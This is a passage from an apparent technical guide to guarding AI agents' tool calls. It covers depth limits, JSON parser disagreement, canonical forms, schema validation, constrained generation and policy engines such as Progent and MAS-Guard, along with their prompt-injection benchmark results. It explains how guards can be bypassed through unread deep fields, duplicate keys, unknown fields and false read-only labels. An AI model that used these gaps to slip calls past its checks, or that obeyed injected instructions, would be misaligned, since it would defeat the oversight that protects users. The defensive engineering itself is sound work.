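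Limiting a schema's depth does not necessarily limit the message's depth. OpenAI gives the example of a web page builder, in which each element contains a list of child elements of the same type. The schema is only a few levels deep, but its definition refers to itself, so it permits pages of any depth. OpenAI also supports a maximum number of items per array, but this restricts only width. A guard behind such a tool still has to count the depth of each message.

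### What deep input has done to libraries

Several libraries set limits that some of their own code did not enforce. Docker's *CVE-2026-29062* reproduces the maintainers' notice about one such fault in Jackson 3.0, which Lutra Security's *jackson-core* (2026) dates to 6 March 2026. Two of Jackson's parsers, which handle different sources of input, did not check the depth, so a deeply nested document could overflow the stack and make the service unavailable. The maintainers had already fixed a related fault in version 2, but version 3 did not receive the full fix until release 3.1.0.

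Protocol Buffers had a similar fault in its Python library, according to Safety's *PyPI* (2026). The parser that converts JSON into messages did not count `Any`, a wrapper type that can contain a message of any other type, toward the depth limit. Nested wrappers could therefore go far beyond the limit and exhaust the program's resources. A patch for another part of the library, distributed by SUSE, repairs such a fault by adding one to the depth when the code enters a nested group, rejecting the message if the depth has reached the limit, and subtracting one when the code leaves the group.

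The decoder for gob, Go's own binary format, has to read through a field to find its end, even if the receiving program ignores that field. Deep nesting in ignored fields could therefore overflow the stack until Go limited nesting to 10,000 levels there too. A guard that skips fields it doesn't recognise needs the same protection.

Schemas that refer to themselves create another risk. Materialize's *MAX_DECODE_DEPTH* explains that a record in Avro, a data format whose files carry their own schema, can contain a record of the same type. Matching data could make a recursive decoder call itself until the stack overflowed, so Materialize, a database, stops the decoder after 128 nested calls. For the same reason, a grammar engine, the part of model-serving software that turns a schema into rules for generation, needs a limit on the schema as well as on the output if it expands definitions recursively.

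### Choosing a limit

Library defaults are a poor guide to what an agent needs. Go derived its limit from the size of the stack, and Apache Arrow copied serde_json's limit of 128 so that any value parsed with that library would also pass Arrow's check. To find out whether 128 was enough, a serde_json developer asked in *Add configurable recursion limit* (erickt, 2016) whether anyone needed to change the limit after it was added in December 2016, and a month later reported that nobody had complained. A user did complain in 2020. In Ruby, a default of 64 blocked legitimate messages, and Protocol Buffers' *[Ruby] Message.decode/encode* (2022) made the limit adjustable.

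It is better to base limits on measurements of real traffic. A developer can run the counter without a limit and record the greatest depth, total size and number of parts for each tool. The depth limit should be above the deepest legitimate message, with some room for growth, but no higher than the lowest limit among the programs that later read the message. Developers can also lower the limit in stages. Protocol Buffers' *Introduce recursion limit in Java text format parsing* announces a limit of 150, later dropping to 100, and lets developers with deeper data set their own.

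Systems must limit size and number of parts as well as depth. In a discussion of Jackson that Lightrun reproduces, the developer yawkat noted that a message can stay within a depth limit but repeat a nested structure thousands of times, which makes it slow to parse. An empty array takes only two characters, so a one-megabyte message can hold nearly half a million arrays without exceeding 64 levels.

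Jackson's *StreamReadConstraints* can also cap the number of tokens (brackets, names and values) in a document. By default, it allows up to 1,000 characters for a number, 50,000 for a name and 20 million for a string, but it does not limit the length of the whole document unless the developer sets a maximum. *JSONParseLimits*, from the Pony language's standard library, recommends raising an individual limit only when a trusted source legitimately needs it.

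All layers of embedded text should count toward the same limits. In the booking call, the outer JSON uses three levels and the `arguments` string uses two. If the total limit is 16 levels, the second parse should start with 13 left, not 16. The guard should also subtract the bytes and parts it has already processed from their limits, and do the same when it unpacks an attachment.

### A guard at 64 and an executor at 1,000

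Suppose a guard uses .NET's default nesting limit of 64, while the executor behind it uses Jackson 2 and accepts 1,000 levels. At level 65, the guard's library returns an error, and the code around the library determines whether the message goes through. That code can fail closed, which means blocking anything the guard could not fully parse and check. If it treats the error as harmless instead, the part the guard did not read passes through.

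| Depth of the message | Guard that blocks the unread remainder | Guard that lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 64 | Checks everything | Checks everything |
| 65 to 1,000 | Blocks the message | Executor reads content that the guard did not check |
| Above 1,000 | Blocks the message | Executor's parser rejects the message |

The unread part can include more than the 936 levels between the two limits, because it can also include shallow fields that come later in the message. Suppose the guard allows stays of up to 14 nights, and a call contains a deeply nested `details` field followed by `"nights": 90`. If the guard stops reading inside `details`, it never reaches `nights`, even though that field is near the top of the structure. If the guard then lets the message pass, the executor could book 90 nights. A guard that skips the deep part and continues would catch this, but would still miss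 anything in the part it skipped.

The same policy has to cover other incomplete checks. If the guard crashes or exceeds its time limit, the harness should treat the missing verdict as a refusal. OpenAI warns that a reply may be incomplete if the model reaches its maximum output length. The counter rejects such a reply if a container is still open at the end. A monitor that only records messages cannot block them, but it can mark a message as not fully read and raise an alert.

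Failing closed also blocks harmless messages. For example, if a system handles 200,000 calls a day and one legitimate call in 100,000 is deeper than 64 levels, the guard will wrongly block about two a day. That is a minor problem if a person can review them, but even with a low average rate, one tool may fail often. In OpenAI's page builder, each nested element adds an object and a list, so 64 levels allow 32 nested elements, or 31 if the innermost has attributes. An outsider could also put deep nesting in a tool result to stop the agent from reading it. Blocking the result can interrupt the task, but passing it without checking it would expose the agent to whatever it contained.

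Setting both limits to the same depth avoids much of this problem. If measurements show that no legitimate calls go deeper than 64 levels, the developer can lower Jackson's limit to 64. If some do, the developer can raise the guard's limit to 1,000. An iterative parser can track 1,000 open brackets in only 125 bytes, using one bit per level, but the guard's rules and logging code must also handle that depth.

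## How can the checker and the program that acts be made to read the same message?

A guard and an executor can both accept a message and still take different values from it. This is parser disagreement: two programs derive different structures from the same bytes. It can happen by accident. Suppose the harness in the hotel example assembles the new dates by pasting text together. It writes a default stay of one night and then adds the number the model asked for:

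```json
{"check_in":"2026-12-04","nights":1,"nights":2}
```

The text fits JSON's grammar, but it contains `nights` twice. Bray's JSON standard, RFC 8259, recommends but doesn't require unique names, and warns that software behaves unpredictably when names repeat. Many parsers report only the last value, others report an error, and some return both. *A new experimental Go API for JSON* (Tsai, Martí and colleagues, 2025) adds that a parser could also merge the values or discard them.

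If the guard keeps the first value and the executor keeps the last, the guard checks the price of one night and the executor books two. The booking is correct, because the guest wanted two nights, but the guard hasn't checked the price of a two-night stay.

A change to the standard looks unlikely. In October 2025, a reader reported the sentence on unique names as an error because it contradicts ECMA-404, a parallel JSON specification. Andy Newton rejected the report the next day, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025).

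### Why testing one program misses it

A developer who tests the guard on this message gets the first value, and one who tests the executor gets the last. Both results match the programs' documented behavior, and both programs follow the standard, so neither test reveals the fault, which exists only when the two are used together. If five programs on a call's path parse the arguments, there are ten pairs that could disagree, and updating the JSON library in one program can change whether it agrees with the other four.

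The audit log can mislead for the same reason. If it stores the guard's reading, it records an approved change to one night, while the hotel bills the guest for two. A reviewer might conclude that somebody altered the booking afterwards. Storing the original text as well would help only if the reviewer knows how each program parsed it. Having the executor log the values it used under the same call identifier is more reliable, because a program can then compare the two entries. The comparison detects a disagreement only after the tool has run.

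Parsers can disagree about more than repeated names. Many store numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format, which can't represent every integer above 9,007,199,254,740,991 (2^53 − 1). If a hotel sends booking numbers that large as JSON numbers, one program may read 9007199254740993 exactly while another rounds it to 9007199254740992, which could be a different guest's booking. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) found that most of the parser pairs they compared disagreed on some inputs, and that using a single shared parse eliminated the disagreements in their tests.

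### Rejecting ambiguous messages

The simplest remedy is to refuse any message that parsers may read in more than one way. The executor can act on a different reading from the guard's only if both programs accept the message, so only one of them needs to refuse it. According to Tsai and colleagues, JSON decoders have generally become stricter to reduce the chance that two programs both accept a message but interpret it differently.

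The guarantee covers only the ambiguities that the parser checks for, and adding checks can break existing programs. Go's older JSON package accepts repeated names and ignores letter case when it matches names to fields. Tsai and colleagues call ignoring case a potential security vulnerability. The new package rejects repeated names and distinguishes upper and lower case. Go (2026) released it with version 1.27 of the language in August 2026, but kept the older package's behaviour for compatibility. A program that uses the older package therefore still accepts repeated names after its developer updates Go. Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide* advises careful testing before switching, because some applications may depend on the old behaviour.

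The decoder also has to be strict at every level of a nested message. In the older Go package, a developer can tell the decoder to reject unknown fields, but Tsai and colleagues note that this setting has no effect inside a type with its own decoding code. A guard could therefore reject an unknown field at the top level of the arguments but accept one inside `changes`. Tsai and colleagues also report that a common way of reading a message from a stream does not reject leftover text after the message ends.

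Thomson and Schinazi (2023), writing for the Internet Architecture Board in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, argue that tolerating unexpected input does damage over time. Their argument goes against the robustness principle, which guided much of the internet's design and holds that programs should be strict in what they send and tolerant in what they receive. If existing programs reject faulty messages, the developer of a new program that sends them notices the fault and has to fix it. If existing programs accept them, the fault spreads until every new program has to accept it too. For example, some web servers broke off an encrypted connection when the client's opening message ended with an empty extension. These servers were so common that client developers had to arrange their messages around the bug.

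Error handling can be too strict. The standard for BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes, once required a router to reset the whole session after one invalid update. Few implementers followed the rule, and many routers treated the affected route as withdrawn instead. A later standard adopted that practice and gave precise rules for each kind of error. If a call contains a repeated field, a guard can likewise refuse that call, let the rest of the agent's task continue, and return an error that names the field.

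In the hotel example, the error also has to reach a developer, because the harness's template, not the model, adds the repeated field and will produce the same fault however often the model retries. Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to software that somebody can update, and a company that buys its booking service from a supplier may not be able to fix the sender.

### I-JSON

To reject ambiguous messages consistently, programs need a common list of what counts as ambiguous. Bray (2015), in *The I-JSON Message Format*, provides one. I-JSON, short for "Internet JSON", is a subset of JSON with these additional rules:

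- The text uses UTF-8, the most common encoding of Unicode characters.
- Strings contain no Unicode fragments that cannot represent a character.
- No object contains the same name twice.
- Numbers should not need more range or precision than the 64-bit floating-point format provides.

A checker has to decode any escapes before comparing names, because JSON lets a sender write the same character in several ways. Receivers may reject messages that break the rules, and a protocol can require them to.

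I-JSON's guarantees follow from RFC 8259. When names are unique, all programs that follow the standard agree on which value belongs to which name. They also agree on the text of strings that contain only valid Unicode characters, and on the exact value of integers from −(2^53 − 1) to 2^53 − 1. A guard and an executor would therefore get the same values from almost any I-JSON message. The exceptions are messages with large or very precise numbers, because the rule about them is only a recommendation. To guarantee agreement, a guard has to reject such numbers or require senders to write them as strings, as Bray recommends. Using strings means changing the schema and every program that uses the field.

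I-JSON doesn't ensure that both programs use the same fields. Bray recommends that protocols tell receivers to ignore fields they don't recognise, so that designers can add new ones without breaking older programs. If the guard is the older program, this can let a field through unchecked. Suppose the booking service adds a field called `upgrade`, which moves the guest to a more expensive room. A guard that still has last month's schema ignores the field, approves the price of a standard room and forwards the message, and the executor books the upgrade. This can happen even when the message is valid I-JSON and both programs follow Bray's recommendation.

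### Canonical form

Two I-JSON messages can contain the same data and still differ in spacing, field order or the way they write a number. A canonical form is the single permitted way to write a given piece of data. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define one for JSON. The input must follow I-JSON. A program removes the spaces between elements, writes strings and numbers as JavaScript does, sorts the names in every object and encodes the result in UTF-8. Array elements keep their order. Here is a message before and after the process:

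```
{ "nights": 2.0, "note": "Caf\u00e9 at 22:00?", "check_in": "2026-12-04" }
{"check_in":"2026-12-04","nights":2,"note":"Café at 22:00?"}
```

The scheme is designed to support signatures and hashes, short codes calculated from the exact bytes of a text. A guard can sign the canonical form of the arguments it approved. Before the executor uses the arguments it has read, it can convert them to canonical form and check the result against the signature. If the two programs have read different numbers of nights, the check fails and the executor stops.

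The executor must take its values from the same parse that it checked. The scheme makes sending the canonical text optional, and most applications are expected to send the original text and canonicalise it only for the signature. If the executor verifies one parse and then parses the original again with another library, it can act on values that no signature covers.

A stricter arrangement allows only canonical text. The executor parses what it receives, writes the result out in canonical form and compares the two texts byte by byte. This detects most problems even if the parser is lenient. If the parser keeps only the last of two `nights` fields, the rewritten text will be missing one. If it rounds a long booking number, the digits will differ. A parser that keeps both copies of a repeated field would write both back, so the executor would still need a separate check for repeats.

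Canonical form has practical drawbacks. Rounding turns 333333333.33333329 into 333333333.3333333, so programs have to send amounts of money and very large numbers as strings. A parser that converts dates as it reads can write `07:45:10Z` back as `07:45:10.000Z`, which breaks the signature on a harmless message. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require programs to keep such values as plain strings while parsing and convert them later. The scheme also preserves strings exactly, so an "é" written as one character differs from an "e" followed by an accent, although they look the same. The single line of sorted fields is harder to read in a log. The document is informational and not an internet standard, so a company can't assume that its suppliers support it.

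The scheme's most important limit for nested messages is that it treats embedded text as an ordinary string. The `arguments` string could contain `nights` twice, and the message around it would still be canonical. Software has to parse the inner document and put it into canonical form before it encodes the outer one.

### Differential testing

When a company can't change the format, it can at least find where its programs parse the same message differently. Differential testing gives two programs the same inputs and compares their results. A developer can run recorded tool calls through the guard's parser and the executor's parser in a test environment, then convert the results to a common form and compare them.

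Go's migration guide describes a tool called jsonsplit that compares the old and new JSON packages on live data. It can run both, return the old package's result and report any difference, so the service behaves as before while developers collect cases. It can also identify which setting caused a difference. Running both packages roughly doubles the processing, so the tool can check a random sample of calls instead of every one. Developers have to review each report, because a difference in output does not always break anything.

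Differential testing cannot guarantee that the two programs agree on untested inputs. If 10,000 randomly chosen calls produce no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement is below about 0.03 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A system with 200,000 calls a day could still have up to about 60 disagreements a day. The estimate applies only to traffic like the sample, which may contain few unusual messages. It also stops being valid when either program changes, so developers should repeat the test after each update.

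### One parse for both programs

The programs can't disagree about a message if only one of them parses it. In this design, the guard turns the text into a data structure, checks that structure and gives it to the executor:

```
call = parse(received_text)          reject anything ambiguous
args = parse(call.arguments)         embedded text, same rules
args = copy of args with only the fields declared in the schema
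if the rules forbid args:            block the call
else:                                log args, run the tool with args
```

The last line runs the tool with `args`, not `received_text`, so every rule checks the same values that the executor will use and the log contains. In the hotel example, a strict parser would reject the repeated `nights`. A lenient one might choose one night or two, but the guard would check the price for the same number of nights that the executor books. A bug in the shared parser could still misread the guest's request, but the guard and the executor would use the same incorrect values.

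Many guards parse a message, approve it and forward the original text. This does not guarantee that the executor acts on what the guard approved. The approval applies to the guard's parsed data structure, but the executor parses the original text again, possibly with another library. If the guard ignored the `upgrade` field or chose one of two values for `nights`, that text still contains what the guard left out. Strict rejection reduces the risk, but only for ambiguities that the guard's developers foresaw.

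The executor often runs on another machine, so the guard has to write the structure out as text for the executor to parse again. The guard writes this text with unique names, safe numbers and no undeclared fields, so different parsers produce the same result from it far more reliably than from the original input. The guard can sign the text together with the call's identifier, so that the executor can detect any later change.

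The writing step must also be correct. Hermerschmidt and colleagues express the requirement as parse(unparse(x)) = x, where "unparse" means to write a structure out as text. The executor should recover the same structure x that the guard wrote, even if a value contains quotation marks or brackets that look like structure. The writing step should encode those characters. Banning them would be simpler but would also block harmless data, such as the apostrophe in the publisher's name O'Reilly. Hermerschmidt and colleagues describe an early use of the approach in Blitzableiter, a tool that parsed Flash files strictly, wrote new files from the parsed content and passed only the new files to the vulnerable Flash Player.

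Dropping undeclared fields solves the problem of the `upgrade` field, but it can also change what a request means. Suppose the model adds `"only_if_free": true`, which the schema doesn't declare, because the guest doesn't want to pay a fee. If the guard drops the field, the hotel changes the booking and charges the fee. For actions that cost money or are hard to undo, rejecting the call and telling the model which field was unknown is safer. According to Go's *Package json*, the new package ignores unknown fields by default but rejects them if the developer sets `RejectUnknownMembers`.

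Parsing embedded text requires a schema that marks which strings contain documents. The guard should parse `arguments`, but it should leave a guest's note as text even if the note looks like JSON. The schema must also mark any text field that a tool later passes to another program for parsing. The design needs an accurate schema for every tool and an executor that accepts the guard's output, which a company may not be able to arrange for services it doesn't control. Rewriting a message also invalidates any signature over its original bytes, although a signature over its canonical form stays valid if the guard changes no data.

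The remedies differ in which disagreements they prevent:

| Cause of disagreement | I-JSON | Canonical text, compared byte by byte | Shared parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected, or one value for both programs |
| Integer beyond 2^53 − 1 | Discouraged | Rejected if rounding changes the digits | One value for both programs |
| Field that the guard does not know | Allowed | Allowed | Dropped or rejected |
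| Repeated name inside embedded text | Not checked | Not checked | Checked if the schema marks the string as a document |
| Date without a time zone | Allowed, though I-JSON recommends against it for timestamps | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row shows a difference in interpretation. Two programs can receive the same string and read it as different times, so the schema has to define what the value means.

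### CBCL, a language designed for agreement

O'Connor's CBCL, the agent language introduced earlier, replaces JSON with a format whose parser comes with mathematical proofs. A message is a nested list in round brackets. There are eight core message types, including `tell`, `ask` and `reply`. A vocabulary that a hotel adds to them, modelled on O'Connor's shipping example, might work as follows:

```
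(lang hotel (change-stay "R-4821" :nights 2))
(tell @booking (stay-change :booking "R-4821" :nights 2) :domain hotel)
```

The sender writes the first line. The receiver finds the definition of `change-stay` in the hotel vocabulary and uses it to expand the message into the second line. Definitions are also CBCL messages, so agents don't need a second parser to read them.

Before installing a vocabulary, the receiver applies the ban on recursion (definitions that refer to themselves) and the limits of 64 levels and 8,192 characters described earlier. The vocabulary must also declare no more than one second of verification time, and it may not redefine any core message type. The receiver expands each message once and doesn't expand the result again, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the definition and the values inserted into it. Each vocabulary has a hash calculated from its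 canonical form. If an agent receives a different definition under a name it already uses, the hashes differ and the agent rejects the new one.

O'Connor's 176 theorems are about a model of the language that he wrote in Lean, a programming language whose software checks proofs. They cover the following parts:

| Part of the design | Theorems |
|---|---|
| Writing messages out as text | 51 |
| Keeping the language deterministic context-free | 50 |
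| Parsing nested lists | 26 |
| Ban on recursion | 13 |
| Recognising valid messages | 9 |
| Agents and their vocabularies | 9 |
| Resource limits | 6 |
| The steps from parsing to verification | 6 |
| Protection of the core message types | 4 |
| Basic data types | 2 |

The proofs show that the parser accepts exactly the messages in the grammar and that it finishes on every input, with either a result or an error. Differential testing can't provide that kind of assurance. The checks are also fast. A simple message passed through the whole process in 386 billionths of a second on an Apple M4 computer.

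However, the proofs apply to the Lean model and to a parser extracted from it. The software meant for practical use is a separate library of about 11,000 lines of Rust code. O'Connor tests it against the extracted parser but has not proved it correct, so anyone who uses it relies partly on differential testing. The proofs about writing messages out also fall short of Hermerschmidt and colleagues' requirement that every structure survive being written and parsed again. O'Connor reports ten specific cases in which a structure does, and a general proof for one class of symbols.

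O'Connor claims that all conforming parsers build the same tree from a given message, because the grammar allows only one. This is an advantage over ambiguous formats, but it would not have prevented the hotel's problem. JSON's grammar also gives only one structure to the message with two `nights` fields. The programs disagree in the next step, when they turn that structure into a table of names and values. CBCL's grammar treats labels such as `:nights` as ordinary symbols, so the grammar alone does not exclude a message that contains `:nights` twice. The code that fills in the definition has to apply a rule for that case, and the rule has to be the same in every implementation. O'Connor acknowledges that implementations may still differ in other ways, such as how they handle Unicode.

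His comparison with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is also uneven. He places MCP in the most complex class of languages because its messages can cause tools to run arbitrary code. He places CBCL in the deterministic context-free class, but a footnote excludes the tools behind it and the actions of agents. If a CBCL message started the same tool, the whole system would be as complex as the one that uses MCP. The nesting in JSON, the format MCP messages use, is also deterministic context-free when judged by syntax alone.

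The evaluation consists of proofs, tests with faulty definitions and messages, speed measurements, and five example vocabularies with 37 message types. It does not test messages written by language models, so it does not show how often such messages would be valid.

The proofs do not cover what a message means or how a tool behaves. An agent might use `:nights 2` to mean a stay of two nights in total, while the hotel's software adds two nights to the existing booking. O'Connor lets a vocabulary's author include example messages with their expected expansions, which the receiver can compare with its own. This would reveal a faulty template, but not the hotel misunderstanding, because the expansions would be the same.

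## What can fixed rules establish about a tool call before it runs?

Once the guard and the executor work from the same parsed values, the guard must decide whether the call may run. Fixed rules make this decision in code, so the same call checked against the same rules and records always gets the same verdict. They can establish that a call has the right form and that its values meet conditions somebody wrote in advance, but not that the user wanted the call, unless somebody has turned the user's wishes into conditions.

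### One payment in five steps

Suppose the hotel asks for a deposit on booking R-4821, and the agent calls a tool named `send_payment` with these arguments (the values are invented):

```json
{
  "recipient": "SUP-0412",
  "amount": 240,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "details": {"booking_id": "R-4821", "reason": "Deposit"}
}
```

The guard first parses the text and rejects anything ambiguous. It then validates the result against the tool's schema:

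```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "recipient": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^SUP-[0-9]{4}$"},
    "amount": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 2000},
    "currency": {"enum": ["EUR", "USD"]},
    "details": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "booking_id": {"type": "string"},
        "reason": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 140}
      },
      "required": ["booking_id", "reason"],
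      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  },
  "required": ["recipient", "amount", "currency", "details"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

For each name in the message, a validator finds the entry under `properties` in the schema and checks the value against the conditions there. If the value is another object, the validator repeats the process inside it. This call passes because the recipient is `SUP-` followed by four digits, the amount is a whole number in range, the currency is on the list, and `details` has its two text fields. The line `"additionalProperties": false` appears twice because it applies only to the object it belongs to.

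The third step is to resolve each value to the thing it names. The schema establishes that `SUP-0412` has the form of a supplier number, but not whose number it is. The guard looks it up in the supplier register and finds a taxi firm. It also looks up R-4821 and finds that the booking belongs to the logged-in guest. Rules should apply to what the guard finds, because the text alone can be misleading. For example, the file path `reports/../keys.txt` begins with the name of a permitted folder but leads out of it, since `..` means the folder above. The guard should also pass the account it found to the executor, because if the executor looks up the supplier again, a change to the register in the meantime could send the money elsewhere.

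Fourth, the guard applies the policy. Suppose payments may go only to suppliers `SUP-0107` (the hotel) and `SUP-0233`, may not exceed 500 euros, and must relate to the guest's own booking. The amount and the booking pass, but the recipient is not on the list. Finally, the guard returns a verdict to block the call.

The guard's verdict does not depend on why the agent chose the taxi firm. It would be the same for an injected instruction in an email as for a miscopied number. A limit on each payment is easier to get around, because an agent could send 300 euros twice. To prevent this, the guard must also keep and check a running total for each guest.

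AWS advises returning error messages that give the category of failure but omit internal details, which an attacker could use to probe further. It also recommends an alarm on the rate of validation failures, since a rise may indicate attempted injection or a misconfigured parameter.

### Constrained generation

A provider can prevent most schema failures while the model is still writing. The strict modes described earlier rely on constrained generation. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a short run of characters, and it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before each choice. A grammar engine tracks the current position in the schema and keeps a stack of the open containers. At each step, it does the following:

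1. It finds the set A of tokens that could continue the text towards a valid document.
2. It masks all other tokens by setting their probability to zero.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Once the model's software has picked a token, it updates the position and the stack.

A token t in A therefore gets the new probability

p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all tokens u in A).

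One token can contain several structural characters, such as `"}}`, so the engine has to test each character in turn and pop the stack at each brace.

The resulting document fits the schema, but its values may be wrong. Suppose the guest wants to pay in pounds, and the model is about to write the value of `currency`. Treating each code as one token, let the model give GBP a probability of 0.90, EUR 0.06 and USD 0.02. The schema permits only EUR and USD, so masking raises EUR to 0.75 and USD to 0.25, and the call goes out in the wrong currency. Without the mask, the model would probably have written GBP and the validator would have rejected the call, but the validator can't detect that EUR or USD is wrong. A schema can reduce this risk by including a value such as `"other"`, which lets the model report that nothing on the list fits.

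Constrained generation doesn't ensure that a call is permitted either, since `SUP-0412` fits the pattern. A developer can put part of the policy in the schema by listing the permitted suppliers as the only possible values. The model then cannot name the taxi firm, though it could still choose the wrong supplier from the list. AWS recommends such lists for any field with a closed set of values.

The guarantee also fails if the model reaches its maximum output length before closing every container. A guard should reject such a call rather than repair it by adding the missing brackets, because the lost part might have changed the call's meaning.

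### How often models get the structure wrong

Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, measured how enforcing a schema changes models' errors. They asked 22 open models, with GPT-4o for reference, to turn emails into JSON. The test has 995 emails in five tasks, whose structures have a depth of two (support tickets), three (three of the tasks) or four (equipment loans). The following totals cover all depths and compare three ways of requesting the structure:

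| How the model received the schema | Fully correct answers | Wrong values or extra fields | Missing fields or values | Failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, with an example | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Enforced through the interface | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Both | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

Each row covers roughly 22,000 answers. The second and fifth columns count answers, while the third and fourth count individual faults, and one answer can have several faults.

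Adding enforcement to the prompt cut outright failures from about 7 per cent of answers to less than 0.1 per cent. The number of fully correct answers hardly changed, while wrong values and extra fields rose by 46 per cent. Part of this rise comes from answers that previously failed and now parse but contain errors. Some models also made more mistakes on emails they had handled correctly without enforcement. DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters gave 433 perfect answers with the prompt alone and 364 with enforcement. The number of GPT-4o answers with at least one fault rose from 473 to 555. Masking could cause this in the way the currency example shows, but the counts are not enough to establish that.

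Many of these faults may be harmless, because even a small difference in the wording of a text field makes an answer imperfect. In the prompt-only test, GPT-4o scored 0.96 out of 1 on individual fields, although only about half of its answers were perfect. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 12,867 fields from 35 PDF documents, applies a different test to each kind of field: an exact match for identifiers, a tolerance for quantities and equivalent meaning for names. The kind of field also matters in a payment, where a misspelt reason does little harm but one wrong digit in the recipient can send money to a stranger.

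The figures provide little evidence about deep nesting. Tenckhoff and colleagues tried more deeply nested tasks but dropped them because the emails GPT-4o generated for them often omitted important values. Their totals also combine all depths, so they do not show the effect of nesting. The 7 per cent figure is not a good estimate for the models that companies use now, because the tested models are older and mostly small, and the Phi-3 family accounts for an unusually large share of the failures.

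Even with enforcement on, the guard still has to validate the finished call. JSONSchemaBench, an earlier benchmark cited by Tenckhoff and colleagues, found that engines differ substantially in their support for advanced schema features.

### Rules about tools and their arguments

A schema describes what any caller may send to a tool, while a policy describes what this agent may do for this user. Several systems provide a language for writing such policies. Cedar, which AWS uses at its gateway, refuses a request unless a `permit` rule matches it, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides any permission. The gateway makes the call's arguments available as `context.input`, so the payment rule could take this form:

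```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_payment", resource)
when {
  ["SUP-0107", "SUP-0233"].contains(context.input.recipient) &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

The AWS guidance gives no measurements of blocked attacks or completed tasks.

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language whose rules have three parts: an event that triggers the rule, conditions to check, and an action that enforces it. Its example concerns financial transactions and amounts to the following:

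```
trigger:      the agent is about to carry out a transaction
condition:    the amount exceeds a set threshold
enforcement:  ask the user to confirm
```

A rule can also make the agent re-examine its own decision, which gives the developer an option between allowing a large payment and forbidding it. *AgentSpec* also includes rules for agents that run code, agents that act in a physical environment, and self-driving vehicles.

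Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, go further by having a language model write the policy for each task. A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and lists conditions on the arguments. In simplified form:

```
allow  send_payment when { recipient in ["SUP-0107", "SUP-0233"], amount <= 500 }
forbid send_payment when { currency == "USD" }, fallback: ask the user
```

Progent checks the forbid rules first. If none matches, it looks for an allow rule whose conditions all hold, and it blocks the call if there is none. The payment to `SUP-0412` matches neither rule, so Progent blocks it by default and returns a message with the reason and an instruction to continue the user's task by other means.

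The language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates, and these are riskier because the new information may contain an injected instruction. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that every call the new policy allows was already allowed. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, tests this by searching for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If the agent learns that the booking is with `SUP-0107`, an update that removes `SUP-0233` from the list takes effect at once. An update that adds `SUP-0412` needs approval, as does one that swaps one supplier for another, because it also allows something new.

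Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the results of banking, travel, messaging and office tools contain injected instructions, the attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. They report that in both tests the agent was as useful with Progent as without it.

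The low figures come mainly from the policies and do not measure the solver's protection. The tests automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to simulate a careless user, so an injected instruction that fooled the policy's author would have taken effect. The first policy, without updates, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. The solver guarantees that the agent's permissions cannot grow unless somebody approves, but the value of this guarantee depends on how carefully that person decides. On AgentDojo, 6 per cent of updates needed approval, a small enough share for a person to review.

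A company can also set general rules that take priority over a task's policy. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy never allows more than the company's rules do. However, under their procedure, a call that the company's rules neither allow nor forbid goes on to the task's policy, which may allow it. A company that wants to restrict payments to two suppliers should therefore have a rule that forbids payments to anyone else, because a rule that allows payments to those two would not be enough.

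### Why fixed checks stop few attacks in one test and most in another

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker result for fixed checks. MAS-Guard protects systems of one or more agents by combining language-model checks with fixed checks on which agents may exchange messages, in which formats and with which capabilities. On six benchmarks with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent, the full system reduced the rate of successful attacks from 27.1 to 4.8 per cent, while the fixed checks alone reduced it only to 26.4 per cent.

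The two sets of rules differ in whether they specify which tools a task needs. Kachuee and colleagues explain that many attacks use permitted routes, valid formats and available tools. In their ASB setup, the fixed checks specified that the user, the agent and the tools could exchange messages, but not which tools suited the task. A call to an attacker's tool satisfied those rules, and attacks succeeded about as often as without a guard (44.7 against 44.6 per cent). Progent's rules list the tools and argument values that a task needs, so the same call would match no allow rule. The two ASB tests used different agents and a different mix of attacks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but this difference in coverage is enough to explain why Progent's rules helped and the checks in the other test did not.

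Kachuee and colleagues add that two of their six benchmarks involve a single agent, so rules about communication between agents rarely apply there. Such rules can still stop an attack that violates them. In one case, an attacker told an agent to send data to a remote reporting service, and a fixed check blocked the message because it contained a web address.

### Who supplied the label?

Policies often exempt tools that only read data. For instance, Shi and colleagues' general rules allowed all read-only tools that they considered non-sensitive. This saves work, but the decision to allow a call then depends on whoever labelled the tool.

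The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach the annotation `readOnlyHint` to a tool. If a guard skips its checks whenever this annotation is true, a dishonest server operator can label `send_payment` as read-only, and the guard, applying its rule correctly to a false label, will skip the checks.

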